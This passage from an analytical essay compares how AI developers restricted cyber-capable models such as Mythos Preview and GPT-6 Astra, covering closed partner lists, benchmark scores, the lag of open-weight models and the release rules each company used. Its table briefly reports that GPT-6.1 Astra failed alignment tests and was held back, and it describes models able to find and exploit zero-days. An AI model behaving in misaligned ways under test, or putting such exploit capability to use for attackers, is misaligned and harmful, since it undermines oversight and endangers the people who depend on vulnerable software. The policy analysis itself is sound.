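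Ball reports that some critics doubted Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, but he notes that the companies in Project Glasswing took the threat seriously. Their participation is weak evidence, since they received credits and early access for joining. Ball also considered the model's abilities about what one would expect from its size and computing power, though that doesn't make them less dangerous.

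OpenAI's GPT-5.5 posed a stronger challenge to the case for restricting Mythos Preview. Later that spring it averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If attackers could get equally good help from GPT-5.5, keeping Mythos closed prevented little. The marginal risk therefore also depends on how much of GPT-5.5's ability its safeguards let attackers use, which these scores don't measure.

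### How much time a closed list can buy

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. On this view, withholding the model is worthwhile even if attackers eventually get one as good, because defenders can fix many software flaws first.

An AISI finding helps to estimate how long the advantage lasts. Recent open-weight models (those with published weights) matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, whereas the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the newer gap held, attackers could expect to download an equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and an equivalent of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

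So a closed list can give defenders some months of advantage, and whether that is worth the drawbacks of restricting access depends on how they use the time. Finding thousands of flaws reduces the risk only to the extent that they are repaired before the advantage ends. A developer could make its restriction easier to justify by publishing how many of the flaws its partners have repaired, and by opening the model to more defenders well before open-weight models catch up.

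The Zero Energy result strengthens the case for caution about Astra. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

### The rule behind each decision

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
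|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger found | Could find and exploit zero-days | Critical cyber capability | Failings in alignment tests |
| What the company relied on to limit harm | A closed list of defenders | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, alignment and access tiers | Holding the model back |
| Alternative to general release | Access for invited organisations | Delay, then a general release without the strongest functions | Delay |
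| First users | 11 partners and over 40 other organisations | Daybreak organisations, then paying customers | None outside the company |
| Condition for wider access | None announced at launch | Better safeguards and verification, with no measurable target | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |
| Closest rule | Sequential in effect, though a failed threshold test would look the same | Threshold | Threshold |

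The Astra decision is the easiest to classify because OpenAI had published its rule beforehand and used the rule's words in its verdict. Benefits may still have had some influence, since the limit was unstated, so OpenAI could have weighed them, and it repeatedly stressed the value of helping defenders.

GPT-6.1 Astra provides the best evidence that the test can change a company's decision, since OpenAI held back a model it had planned to sell. Mythos Preview is the hardest case to interpret, because Anthropic's policy by then called for weighing benefits and drawbacks. That weighing could also have favoured the closed list if most of the early benefit would come from a few dozen organisations whose software everyone else uses.
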